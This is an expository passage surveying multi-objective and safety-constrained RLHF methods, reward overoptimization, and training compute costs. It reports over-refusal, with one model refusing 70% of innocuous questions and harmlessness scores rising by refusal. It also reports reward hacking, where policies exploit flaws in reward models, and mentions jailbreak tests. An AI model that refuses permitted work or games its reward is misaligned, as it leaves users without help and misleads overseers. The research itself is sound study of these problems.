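Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, kept the weighted sum but split human feedback by type of error. They trained T5-large, a small language model from Google, to answer questions from supplied passages. Annotators marked irrelevant or repetitive phrases, unsupported facts and missing information in its answers, and Wu and colleagues trained one reward model on each kind of mark. The relevance model gives +1 or −1 to each part of a sentence between commas or semicolons. The factuality model gives +1 or −1 to each sentence, and the completeness model gives one score to the whole answer. Before the usual KL penalty, the reward at token $t$ is

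$$r_t = \sum_k \sum_j w_k\, \mathbf{1}[t = T_j^k]\, R_k(x,y,j)$$

where $T_j^k$ is the last token of the $j$-th segment that reward model $k$ scores. PPO therefore gets information about where an error occurred as well as whether the answer contained one.

The default weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. Wu and colleagues then trained the model again with two other relevance weights, keeping the factuality and completeness weights the same. The scores below come from the reward models themselves.

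| Relevance weight | Length relative to default | Relevant parts | Factual sentences | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 76% | 64% | 76% | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 100% | 51% | 82% | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 111% | 43% | 86% | 0.24 |

A higher weight on relevance made answers shorter and also less factual, although the weight on factuality had not changed. The formula suggests a reason. A factual sentence with two off-topic parts gets 0.5 for factuality and loses the relevance weight twice, so its reward before completeness and the KL penalty is +0.1 at a weight of 0.2, −0.1 at 0.3 and −0.3 at 0.4. A small change in the weight therefore determines whether padding an answer with material from the passages raises the reward. Wu and colleagues observed that penalising such material led the model to rely less on the passages and make more factual errors.

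Removing a reward model altogether had larger effects. Without the relevance model, answers were about three quarters longer and copied long stretches of the passages. Without the factuality model, answers were direct but did not use the passages and contained made-up information.

The narrower questions were easier to learn. The completeness model picked the right answer in 70.9% of pairs, compared with 57.2% for a model of overall preference. The final answers improved modestly. Annotators preferred them in 30.5% of comparisons with answers from ordinary preference training, preferred the ordinary answers in 24.5%, and called the rest ties. Using three reward models instead of one added only about 1% to training time, but every new set of weights required another training run.

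### Averaging separately trained models

A developer who wants to offer ten different weightings would need ten such runs. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, instead ran reinforcement learning once for each reward, always from the same starting model, and averaged the resulting parameters:

$$\theta(\lambda) = \sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i, \qquad \lambda_i \geq 0, \quad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1$$

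A user who cares mostly about the first objective sets $\lambda_1$ high, with no further training. Such averaging fails for networks trained from scratch, but Rame and colleagues argue that it works here because runs from a shared pretrained model stay close together. Their working hypothesis is that, for every reward $R_k$,

$$R_k\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i\Big) \geq \sum_i \lambda_i R_k(\theta_i)$$

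The right-hand side is the average reward from picking one of the specialised models at random with probabilities $\lambda_i$. If the hypothesis holds, the averaged model earns at least this much reward. Rame and colleagues proved an approximate version for a simplified case with quadratic rewards, but the rest of the support is experimental.

In one experiment, LLaMA-7B was trained to summarise text, with one reward for completeness and another for factuality. Averaging the models from two training runs produced a front close to that of weighted-sum training, which needed a separate run for every point. Measured by the area between the front and an ideal point, where lower is better, averaging did slightly worse on news articles (0.367 against 0.340) and slightly better on Reddit posts (1.176 against 1.186).

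### Multi-objective direct preference optimisation

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, made each run cheaper. Their method, MODPO, extends direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on human comparisons without reinforcement learning. DPO starts from the best policy under a KL penalty, which is proportional to the reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, and solves for the reward:

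$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The normalising factor $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out of the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt. DPO can therefore adjust the policy directly until the rewards implied by the policy predict which answer people preferred.

MODPO applies this to a weighted sum. It takes human comparisons for one objective $k$ and reward models for the others, and minimises

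$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{w_k}\,\Delta - \frac{1}{w_k}\sum_{i \neq k} w_i\left(r_i(x,y_w) - r_i(x,y_l)\right)\right)\right]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $y_w$ is the answer people preferred and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. $\Delta$ measures how far the policy has shifted towards $y_w$ and away from $y_l$, relative to the reference model. Suppose the comparisons concern helpfulness, and helpfulness and safety have equal weight. If the more helpful answer is also 2 points safer, the second term is 2 and the policy must favour that answer strongly to fit the comparison. If the more helpful answer is 2 points less safe, the policy can fit the comparison while favouring the other answer.

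Zhou and colleagues trained models at six weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness, using prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers. MODPO generally did better on helpfulness. Weighted-sum reinforcement learning did slightly better on harmlessness, but a model can score well on that by refusing to reply. Each MODPO model took 4.0 GPU hours to train and each reinforcement-learning model took 13.8, so all six weightings took about 24 GPU hours with MODPO and 83 with reinforcement learning. These figures exclude training the reward models. MODPO still needs a separate run for each weighting, so users can choose only among the weightings already trained.

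### Models that take the weights as an input

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, trained a single model to generate answers to match scores given in its prompt. They first scored every answer in a dataset with every reward model, wrote those scores into the prompt, and trained the model to reproduce the answer. Poor answers taught the model what low-scoring answers look like. Few answers in the dataset scored well on everything, so they prompted the model with high scores to generate more. They discarded any that fell below a threshold on every objective and continued training on the rest.

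When someone uses the model, a rule converts weights into the scores requested in the prompt. With $N$ objectives, the requested score is the highest in the data for any objective with a weight of at least $1/N$. For a smaller weight $w$, it is a fraction $Nw$ of the way from the lowest score to the highest. For weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the requested scores are the highest score on the first objective and a score 60% of the way up the range on the second.

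When trading harmlessness against helpfulness, this model produced a better front than either rewarded soups or weighted-sum reinforcement learning, and used about 10% of the latter's GPU hours. Answers scored higher when the prompt requested higher scores, but their scores were not guaranteed to match the request. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that prompts of this kind can also be sensitive to how the weights are written.

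Other versions change how the model receives the weights or which values they can take. *Panacea* (2024) feeds the weights into the model's parameters through a small adapter, and reports good Pareto fronts with up to ten objectives. *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (2024) accepts negative weights, so a user can ask for less verbose answers by giving verbosity a negative weight, as in (0.8, −0.6).

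### Preference vectors

Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, returned to arithmetic on parameters. For each objective they ran DPO twice, once on the human comparisons and once with the winner and loser swapped. The difference between the two models is the preference vector, and a user adds as much of each vector as desired:

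$$\theta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \eta_1\left(\theta_{\text{helpful}} - \theta_{\text{unhelpful}}\right) + \eta_2\left(\theta_{\text{harmless}} - \theta_{\text{harmful}}\right)$$

A negative $\eta$ reverses the preference. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, the harmlessness score was 3.25 with the swapped runs and 1.27 without them.

The four runs took 4 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 31 hours for rewarded soups. Preference vectors scored higher on helpfulness (2.00 against 1.81) but lower on harmlessness (3.25 against 5.57), so neither method was better on both. Adding an objective takes two more runs and doesn't change the existing vectors, but the objectives still interfere with each other. On the smaller LLaMA-3.2-3B, adding vectors for honesty and psychological support lowered helpfulness from 1.39 to 1.01 and harmlessness from 3.59 to 2.67.

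The table compares the number of models to train, leaving out reward models.

| Method | Models to train | With 3 objectives and 10 weightings |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted-sum reinforcement learning | one per weighting | 10 |
| Rewarded soups | one per objective | 3 |
| MODPO | one per weighting, without reinforcement learning | 10 |
| Rewards-in-Context | one | 1 |
| Preference vectors | two per objective | 6 |

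### Whether a score stays valid as it rises

Methods that train on learned scores assume that raising the score keeps improving the answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) showed that this can fail with a single score. The study used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised policies against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the true score, given by the large model, rose and then fell. Under reinforcement learning, the true score followed $d(a - b \log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. This curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. Training the smaller models on more data reduced the problem. A KL penalty had only the same effect as stopping early, although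 Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings.

DPO is also prone to overoptimisation, even though it uses no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's judgements used as the true score.

A front measured with the reward models used in training can look excellent after the true quality has started to fall, which weakens some of the evidence for the fronts. Rame and colleagues measured their summarisation front that way, and acknowledged that a policy may exploit flaws in such rewards. The safety comparison by Zhou and colleagues is stronger because they graded the answers with the reward models that had generated the comparisons, as Gao and colleagues did. Meta checked its progress against another reward model, trained on public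 data, and saw no divergence. It suggested that repeated updates may have helped, since it kept collecting comparisons of its newest models' answers.

When Liang and colleagues rebuilt the preference vectors for LLaMA-3.1-8B using PPO instead of DPO, the model's helpfulness score rose from 2.00 to 2.47 and its harmlessness score from 3.25 to 5.93. But the model also became less useful, refusing to answer 70% of innocuous factual questions, up from 10%.

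Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons, a quarter of which were deliberately mislabelled. They pointed out that a policy can still exploit one model that overrates an answer if the five scores are averaged. Taking the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement among the models, reduced over-optimisation under PPO. Combined with a KL penalty of 0.01, either method prevented over-optimisation with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which noticeably hurt performance.

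A weighted sum of different objectives has the same weakness as the average, because a large error in one score can outweigh real losses in the others. The remedy is harder to apply here. Five models that score the same quality should agree, so disagreement is a sign of error, but relevance and completeness scores can differ without either being wrong. Even models that score the same quality can share systematic errors, so *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) describes ensembles as a partial defence.

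Other teams put a limit on each reward model or changed the weights during training. *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (2026) brought adjustable trade-offs to group-based training. According to *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy can exploit a fixed weighted sum even when each reward in it is valid, so better reward models would not solve every problem.

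## Safety as a constraint in training from human feedback, from 2023

If true quality starts to fall once a reward model's score passes some level, training should stop raising the score there. A constraint can enforce that stopping point, and it can also keep harmful behaviour below a limit. In 2023 two groups tried using the multiplier to enforce these constraints on language models.

### Stopping each score at its proxy point

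Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, define a *proxy point* as the score on a reward model beyond which quality gets worse as the score rises. They looked for proxy points using GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next reply in everyday conversations. The reward combined a METEOR score and an intent score. METEOR measures how closely the model's reply matches the wording of the real human reply, allowing for synonyms. The intent score is 1 if a classifier puts the two replies in the same category, such as a question, and 0 otherwise.

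The researchers measured true quality as the average of six automatic metrics, three for overlap with the human reply and three for variety. They chose these metrics because the average first rises and then falls as either reward score grows, and did not claim that the metrics match human judgement. The experiment therefore tests a remedy for over-optimisation but gives little evidence of how often human readers would notice the problem.

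To find the proxy points, they trained policies on one score at a time without a KL penalty, then fitted a surface that predicted quality from both scores. The peak of this surface differed from the proxy points found separately because the two scores are correlated. Thresholds taken from the peak led to better final quality than thresholds taken from the separate points. A developer who adds a third reward model would therefore have to measure all the proxy points again.

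The best method, ξ-PPO, keeps the policy as close as possible to the original model while requiring each score to equal its threshold, 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR. It combines the advantages as

$$A = \Big(2 - \sum_{i=1}^{2} \tanh \xi_i\Big) A_{\text{KL}} + \sum_{i=1}^{2} \tanh(\xi_i)\, A_i$$

where $\xi_i$ is the multiplier for score $i$ and the tanh function keeps each weight between −1 and 1. While the intent score is below 0.48, its multiplier rises and training pushes the score up. Above 0.48 the multiplier falls, and once it is negative, a higher intent score counts against the answer. When both weights are near zero, training mostly pulls the policy back towards the original model.

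Over five runs with different random seeds, ξ-PPO and a version with minimum scores instead of exact targets beat PPO with fixed weights. The comparison was reasonably fair, since the fixed weights were tuned over ten runs, as many as were used to search for the proxy points. ξ-PPO also stayed more stable when training ran three times as long as planned. But quality fell when Moskovitz and colleagues set the thresholds 10% too low or too high.

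Finding accurate thresholds requires some measurement of true quality, which the reward models were meant to replace. A search that adjusted the thresholds within a single run saved computation but still required measuring true quality.

### How Safe RLHF separates harm from helpfulness

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on harm. Annotators first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, from hate speech to financial crime, and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For example, if a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness.

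Annotators agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. Asking about helpfulness and safety separately thus made the labels more consistent before any constraint was applied.

The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings in the usual way. The cost model needs more than rankings, because comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every cost would leave all the rankings intact but would make a limit of zero meaningless. Dai and colleagues therefore added the safety labels to the loss:

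$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(C(y_w) - C(y_l)\big) + \log \sigma\big(s_w C(y_w)\big) + \log \sigma\big(s_l C(y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here $y_w$ is the more harmful answer, $y_l$ is the less harmful one, and $s$ is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one. The first term trains the cost model to give the more harmful answer a higher cost. The other two push the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it. For example, a harmless answer with a cost of −2 adds 0.13 to the loss through its label term, while one with a cost of +2 adds 2.13. When Dai and colleagues used the raw output of an ordinary safety classifier as the cost instead, harmlessness improved much less than with the cost model.

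### The training step

Dai and colleagues first wrote the goal as a cost of at most zero for every possible answer. They considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. In the notation used earlier, the limit $d$ was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two.

PPO computes separate advantages for reward and cost, at the price of a second critic. The method also splits the KL penalty between them. With $k$ for the log-ratio of policy to reference probability,

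$$\hat{r} = R - \tfrac{\beta}{2}k, \qquad \hat{c} = C + \tfrac{\beta}{2}k$$

The combined objective is divided by $1+\lambda$, as in the robotics work of Stooke and colleagues, and the algebra shows why the split is useful:

$$\frac{\hat{r} - \lambda \hat{c}}{1+\lambda} = \frac{R - \lambda C}{1+\lambda} - \frac{\beta}{2}k$$

The multiplier cancels out of the KL term. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty keeps a weight of 0.05 whatever $\lambda$ is. If the reward carried the whole penalty, its weight would be 0.05 at $\lambda = 1$ but only 0.01 at $\lambda = 9$, so the policy could drift most freely when the pressure for safety was highest. (The cancellation is only approximate in practice, because PPO clips the reward and cost parts separately.)

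The multiplier follows

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha \lambda_k (\bar{C} - d)$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size and $\bar{C}$ is a moving average of the cost model's scores. Working with the logarithm keeps $\lambda$ positive. It also makes large multipliers move faster. If $\alpha = 0.01$ and the average cost is 5 above the limit, one update takes $\lambda$ from 1 to 1.05, or from 4 to 4.89. The moving average stops a single unusual batch from changing $\lambda$ much, but it also delays the response when the cost really does change.

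### Three rounds and seven fixed weights

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following model built on Meta's LLaMA, and ran the procedure three times. In each round they collected new answers and labels, retrained both scoring models and then trained the policy. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the latest model and added the prompts that exposed weaknesses.

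Crowdworkers labelled 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. In human comparisons, the final model's Elo rating was 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. New labels and new attack prompts contributed to these gains along with the constraint, so the gains do not measure the effect of the constraint alone.

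To isolate that effect, Dai and colleagues trained models with the reward $R - \nu C$, keeping $\nu$ fixed at one of seven values between 0.01 and 100, and had GPT-4 compare them with Alpaca-7B. Values of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one objective at the expense of the other. Values of 1 and 2 balanced the two better but still did worse than Safe RLHF.

In theory, a well-chosen fixed weight has a better chance than this result suggests. In the example of terse and thorough answers, a KL penalty made the fixed weight of 1.56 produce exactly the mix that the limit required. Here, the best weight may lie between two of the seven fixed weights, or the changing multiplier may have led training along a better path. The KL penalty may also explain the result, because the formula $R - \nu C$ is not divided by $1+\nu$, so a larger $\nu$ makes the penalty smaller relative to the score.

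The practical advantage is easier to defend, because one run with a limit did better than any of seven runs with fixed weights. But the developer still has to choose the limit, the step size and the starting multiplier, and Dai and colleagues changed all three between the first round and the second.

### Very safe answers and the average

A limit on average harm lets very safe answers offset unsafe ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* tested this on prompts where Alpaca-7B already met the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. About a third of the answers in each batch were still unsafe after training with Safe RLHF, compared with only a few after training with RePO, the paper's method.

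RePO divides each batch in two. Safe answers train the policy on helpfulness alone, so it gains nothing by making them even safer. Unsafe answers train it on helpfulness minus $\lambda$ times cost, divided by $1+\lambda$. The penalty weight grows with the average of the positive costs,

$$\lambda \leftarrow \min\left(\lambda + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\left[\max(C, 0)\right],\; \lambda_{\max}\right)$$

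and never falls. It is not a true Lagrange multiplier. The usual duality theorem needs a policy that satisfies the constraint with room to spare, and no average of positive costs can be below zero.

The table compares the methods on two starting models. The cost model that judged the answers also supplied the training signal. GPT-4 mostly judged answers to other prompts, many of them designed to provoke harmful ones, so its percentages are not directly comparable with the cost model's.

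| Starting model | Method | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Safe according to cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | none | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
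| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

Tightening the limit on average cost, as Dai and colleagues did when they moved it from 0 to −3, may not be enough to answer the objection. In the table, Safe RLHF's average cost on Alpaca-7B was −12.50, far below either limit, but the cost model still rated more than 9% of the answers unsafe.

RePO and Safe RLHF differed in more than rectification in this comparison, though the paper treats it as a test of rectification alone. For Alpaca-7B, the paper used the Safe RLHF model that Dai and colleagues had released after their first round. For Llama3.2-3B, it trained its own Safe RLHF model, with a learning rate less than half of RePO's. The direction of the result is plausible, but these differences may explain part of the gap.

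RePO does not guarantee that every answer is safe either. Its theorem requires a penalty that can grow without limit, but the experiments capped $\lambda$ at 15 for Alpaca-7B and 80 for Llama3.2-3B.

### Damping the multiplier

The oscillation that Stooke and colleagues studied in robots also appears with language models. Moskovitz and colleagues tried a version that maximised both scores while capping each at its proxy point, and in one run they saw its multipliers swing wildly. They warned that averaging over several runs can hide such swings.

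*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) explains the problem with a simple game. One player chooses $x$ to raise the product $xy$ and the other chooses $y$ to lower it. The solution is $x = y = 0$, but if both take simultaneous gradient steps of size 0.1, they spiral away from it. Their distance from the solution grows by about 0.5% with each step, and by 64% after 100 steps. As with the terse and thorough styles, the average over training may be close to the solution while the last policy is not.

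Their optimistic method first predicts the next policy and multiplier and then uses these predictions to make the actual updates. For the multiplier, their experiment replaces the current gradient $g_t$ with

$$2g_t - g_{t-1}$$

If the gradient was 3 in the last batch and is 1 in this one, the corrected value is −1, so the multiplier starts to fall before the cost has come down to its limit. Over training, the corrected values add up to the accumulated gradient plus the current one. These two parts are close to the integral and proportional terms of a PID controller, applied here to the logarithm of $\lambda$.

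Li and colleagues proved that with exact updates over all possible policies, the final policy and multiplier converge to the solution at a geometric rate. The proof assumes that some policy meets every constraint by some margin, that rewards are bounded, and that the reference model gives every possible answer at least some minimum probability. For neural networks, they proved convergence only to a neighbourhood of the solution. The size of this neighbourhood depends on the error in each update and on the minimum probability. That probability is tiny for long texts, since a 512-token answer would have a probability of about $10^{-154}$ even if every token had a probability of one half.

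The proof also uses natural-gradient steps for the policy, whereas the Alpaca-7B experiment used ordinary PPO and corrected only the multiplier. The optimistic method ended with higher reward and better safety scores than the standard method, but Li and colleagues deliberately chose settings that would destabilise the standard method. Their learning rate was about five times that of Safe RLHF, and their multiplier step was at least twelve times as large. The optimistic method therefore tolerates aggressive settings better, but the experiment does not show that it does better with moderate ones.

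### Finding the multiplier before training

Offline methods avoid the interaction between policy and multiplier by working from stored data. Li and colleagues describe a one-shot approach, due to Xinmeng Huang and colleagues (2024), that relies on the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Substituting that policy into the Lagrangian leaves a function of the multiplier alone:

$$D(\lambda) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\exp\left(\frac{R(x,y) - \lambda\,(C(x,y) - d)}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

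This function is convex, so a developer can sample answers from the reference model, score them, find the $\lambda$ that minimises $D$, and then train once with that value. The 1.56 in the terse-and-thorough example came from the same kind of calculation. Li and colleagues object that the formula describes the best of all possible policies, which a real network may not be able to reach. In that case, the precomputed $\lambda$ does not guarantee that the trained model meets the limit.

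SACPO, by Akifumi Wachi and colleagues (2024), uses DPO to train first for helpfulness and then for safety. In the RePO paper's experiments, when training started from Alpaca-7B, GPT-4 rated 59.5% of SACPO's answers safe, compared with 51.2% for Safe RLHF. When training started from Llama3.2-3B, SACPO raised helpfulness by 2.90, more than any other method tested, but GPT-4 rated only 25.0% of its answers safe.

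### Errors in the measured cost

All these methods depend on the cost model. In Dai and colleagues' tests, it correctly classified 95.6% of answers as safe or unsafe in the first round, but only about 85% in the next two. Errors are more serious during training than in these tests, because the policy can learn to exploit them.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports that Safe RLHF's cost model flagged 422 of 466 safe answers as unsafe, partly because it reacts to words such as "dangerous" even in a refusal. That would mean an overall accuracy of 58%. *RePO*, however, reports a safety accuracy of 86% for a cost model trained on Safe RLHF's data, which agrees with Dai and colleagues' later rounds. The disagreement may come from different model versions or cut-offs.

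The paper also argues that the loss itself is flawed. It considers two safe answers, one with a cost of −0.9 and another that is slightly more harmful. Comparisons push the second answer's cost up, while its safety label pushes it down. With $K$ answers there are $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons but only $K$ labels, so the paper concludes that five answers are enough to push the second answer's cost above zero. But the loss, as Dai and colleagues wrote it, includes both answers' labels with every comparison, so the label terms increase in proportion to the comparisons. Setting the derivative to zero then gives the second answer a cost of −0.45, which is still safe.

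Even with perfect labels, a measured average is an estimate. A *high-confidence constraint* therefore requires an upper confidence bound to stay within the limit. Suppose 25 of 1,000 new answers are harmful. The measured rate is 2.5%, but the 95% upper bound is about 3.3%, so the model would fail a limit of 3%. The bound accounts for chance variation in sampling, but not for mistakes by the cost model or kinds of prompts missing from the sample.

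A *distributional constraint* limits a feature of the costs other than their overall average, such as the average of the worst 5%. If 95 answers each have a cost of −13 and five each have a cost of +4, the overall average is −12.15, but the average of the worst 5% is +4, which breaks a limit of zero. Limiting the average of the worst 5% is stricter than limiting the overall average and more lenient than limiting every answer. The average of the worst 5% is also harder to estimate than the overall average, because in a batch of 128 answers it is based on only about six.

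### What a fixed penalty certifies

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* does away with the changing multiplier and maximises

$$J_R(\pi) - \lambda \max\left(0,\; J_C(\pi) - d\right)$$

with $\lambda$ fixed. This works better than a fixed weight on cost because the penalty disappears once the average cost is within the limit. In the terse-and-thorough example, the limit allows thorough answers a third of the time. With $\lambda = 2$, more thorough answers raise the objective up to that point and lower it afterwards, so the best policy is exactly the required mix. Any $\lambda$ above 4/3 gives the same result, whereas an ordinary fixed weight of 2 would make every answer terse.

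The certificate is a theorem that if no reward is larger than $R_{\max}$ in absolute value and $\lambda \geq R_{\max}/\epsilon$, the policy that maximises this objective has an average cost of at most $d + \epsilon$ and earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the limit. The cost bound holds because a policy that exceeded the limit by more than $\epsilon$ would score below $R_{\max} - \lambda\epsilon$, which is at most zero. The best policy within the limit incurs no penalty, so it scores higher if its average reward is at least zero.

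That last condition does not follow from the stated assumptions, because rewards can be negative. Without it, $\lambda$ has to be twice as large.

The guarantee is also weak at the settings used in the experiments, which set $\lambda$ to 20 and clipped scores at 50. If $R_{\max}$ is 50, the theorem allows an excess of 2.5, but the paper's cost model gives scores between 0 and 1, so every policy satisfies the bound. Even if rewards never exceeded 10, the permitted excess would be 0.5. Reducing it to 0.05 with $R_{\max} = 50$ would require a $\lambda$ of 1,000.

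The theorem also assumes that training finds the exact optimum, and it leaves out the KL penalty used in the experiments. It covers only the average cost over the training prompts, as measured by the cost model. It does not cover new attacks, and the paper says its models may not stay safe as attacks evolve.

In the exact problem, raising the penalty beyond the necessary level does not reduce helpfulness. In practice, the size of the penalty still mattered. When $\lambda$ varied between 3 and 10, many answers to jailbreak prompts (attempts to trick the model into ignoring its safety training) remained unsafe. A fixed $\lambda$ of 30 made all the answers safe according to the cost model but greatly reduced helpfulness. A developer therefore still has to tune a weight, much as with an ordinary penalty.

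The most useful evidence comes from an experiment that varied the cost model and the training objective separately. Human evaluators judged each trained model's answers to the 200 prompts of JailbreakBench, a public test of jailbreak attacks.

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | changing multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | fixed penalty | 67.5% | 62.5% |
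| Certifiable Safe RLHF | changing multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | fixed penalty | 91.5% | 85.5% |

The fixed penalty helped with either cost model, which supports the claim that a changing multiplier is not always necessary. The new cost model alone, used with the changing multiplier, raised the share of safe answers by 14 points, while the new penalty alone raised it by 10.5. Part of the improvement may come from the dataset's similarity to this kind of test, since *Certifiable Safe RLHF* built it partly from 200 jailbreak prompts modelled on JailbreakBench.

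## What PPO and GRPO cost as objectives are added

Safe RLHF ran five networks besides the policy: a reference model, a reward model, a cost model and a critic for each of the two scores. From 2024, many developers moved to GRPO, which has no critics. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, attribute the move largely to lower memory use and simpler training at scale. With GRPO, adding objectives takes much less memory, but the change did little to speed up generating the answers, the slowest part of training.

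### Memory

A network in training takes far more memory than one that only scores text. *ZeRO* (2019) gives the usual accounting for Adam, the standard optimiser, when most of the arithmetic uses 16-bit numbers. Each trained parameter needs 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a 32-bit copy of the weight and 32-bit running averages of the gradient and its square. A frozen parameter needs only the 2 bytes for its weight. A network with 7 billion parameters takes 112 GB if trained and 14 GB if frozen.

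| Set-up | Trained networks | Frozen networks | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | policy, critic | reference, reward model | 252 GB |
| PPO with a limit on cost | policy, critic, cost critic | reference, reward model, cost model | 378 GB |
| GRPO with a learned reward | policy | reference, reward model | 140 GB |
| GRPO with learned reward and cost | policy | reference, reward model, cost model | 154 GB |
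| GRPO with rule-based rewards | policy | reference | 126 GB |

The setup in the last row uses 126 GB less than the one in the first. Dropping the critic saves 112 GB, and replacing the reward model with a program saves the other 14 GB. The 2024 experiment that introduced GRPO still used a learned reward model, so it got only the saving from dropping the critic.

The limit on cost adds 126 GB of memory under PPO, including a second critic. Under GRPO it adds 14 GB, or almost nothing if a program measures the cost. PPO can do without the second critic when the reward weights are fixed, because one critic can predict the weighted sum, and each further reward model then adds 14 GB. When the multiplier changes during training, constrained methods usually learn one critic for reward and another for cost, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

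Developers can also train fewer parameters. *Efficient RLHF* (2023) trained the policy and critic with LoRA, which updates only small matrices added to each model. It left out full PPO training because of its "extreme cost".

These figures exclude the cache that a model keeps while generating text, which stores two vectors per layer for every token so far. In a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, a common shape at this size, the cache takes about 0.5 MB per token. An answer of 16,384 tokens needs 8.6 GB, and a group of 16 such answers needs 137 GB, more than the two networks in the last row of the table. Newer designs store less. The model in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, shares each stored vector among six attention heads, so its cache needs a sixth as much memory. PPO needs the same cache for the same number of answers.

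### Why dropping the critic saves little time

*ReaL* (2024) counts six model calls in an iteration of PPO. The policy generates answers, which the reward model, critic and reference model each process. The policy and critic are then updated. GRPO removes the two critic calls. Besta and colleagues estimate that a backward pass, which computes gradients, takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass. If all networks are the same size, PPO then takes about as much computation per token as ten forward passes, and GRPO with a reward model about as much as six.

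Time falls by much less than 40%, because the calls run at very different speeds. A network can process a finished answer of 10,000 tokens in one pass, but generating it takes 10,000 sequential passes. Each pass fetches the weights and the cache from memory, and *SortedRL* (2026) identifies this memory traffic as the main limit on speed.

*Seer* (Qin, He and colleagues, 2025) reports timings for three training workloads at Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models. Generation took 84%, 63% and 87% of iteration time, and the update took 14%, 31% and 10%. If a critic doubled the update time, iterations would take 14%, 31% and 10% longer, which is a rough estimate of the time GRPO saves by not having one.

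Generation also took more than 60% of training time in other measurements. It took 65% on average across four algorithms with a 1.5-billion-parameter model in *SRT* (2026), and 64% with a 7-billion-parameter model in *EfficientRollout* (2026). In *TAILROLL* (2026), which used a 14-billion-parameter model and a cap of 16,000 tokens, it took 1,946 seconds of a 3,135-second step, or 62%. All of these papers present ways to speed up generation, which is a reason to test on workloads where it is slow.

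### Waiting for the longest answer

A few answers take up much of that time. In one 7-billion-parameter run in *EfficientRollout*, half the answers were complete after 13 seconds and 99% after 30, but the GPUs needed until 88 seconds to finish the last 1%. Qin and colleagues saw answers range from a few hundred tokens to 96,000, and in one workload the final stretch, with only a few answers left, took nearly half of generation time.

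Continuous batching reduces the waste by starting a new answer as soon as one finishes. Answers from *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model, averaged 14,628 tokens under a cap of 32,000, so fixed batches would have wasted up to 54% of the computation.

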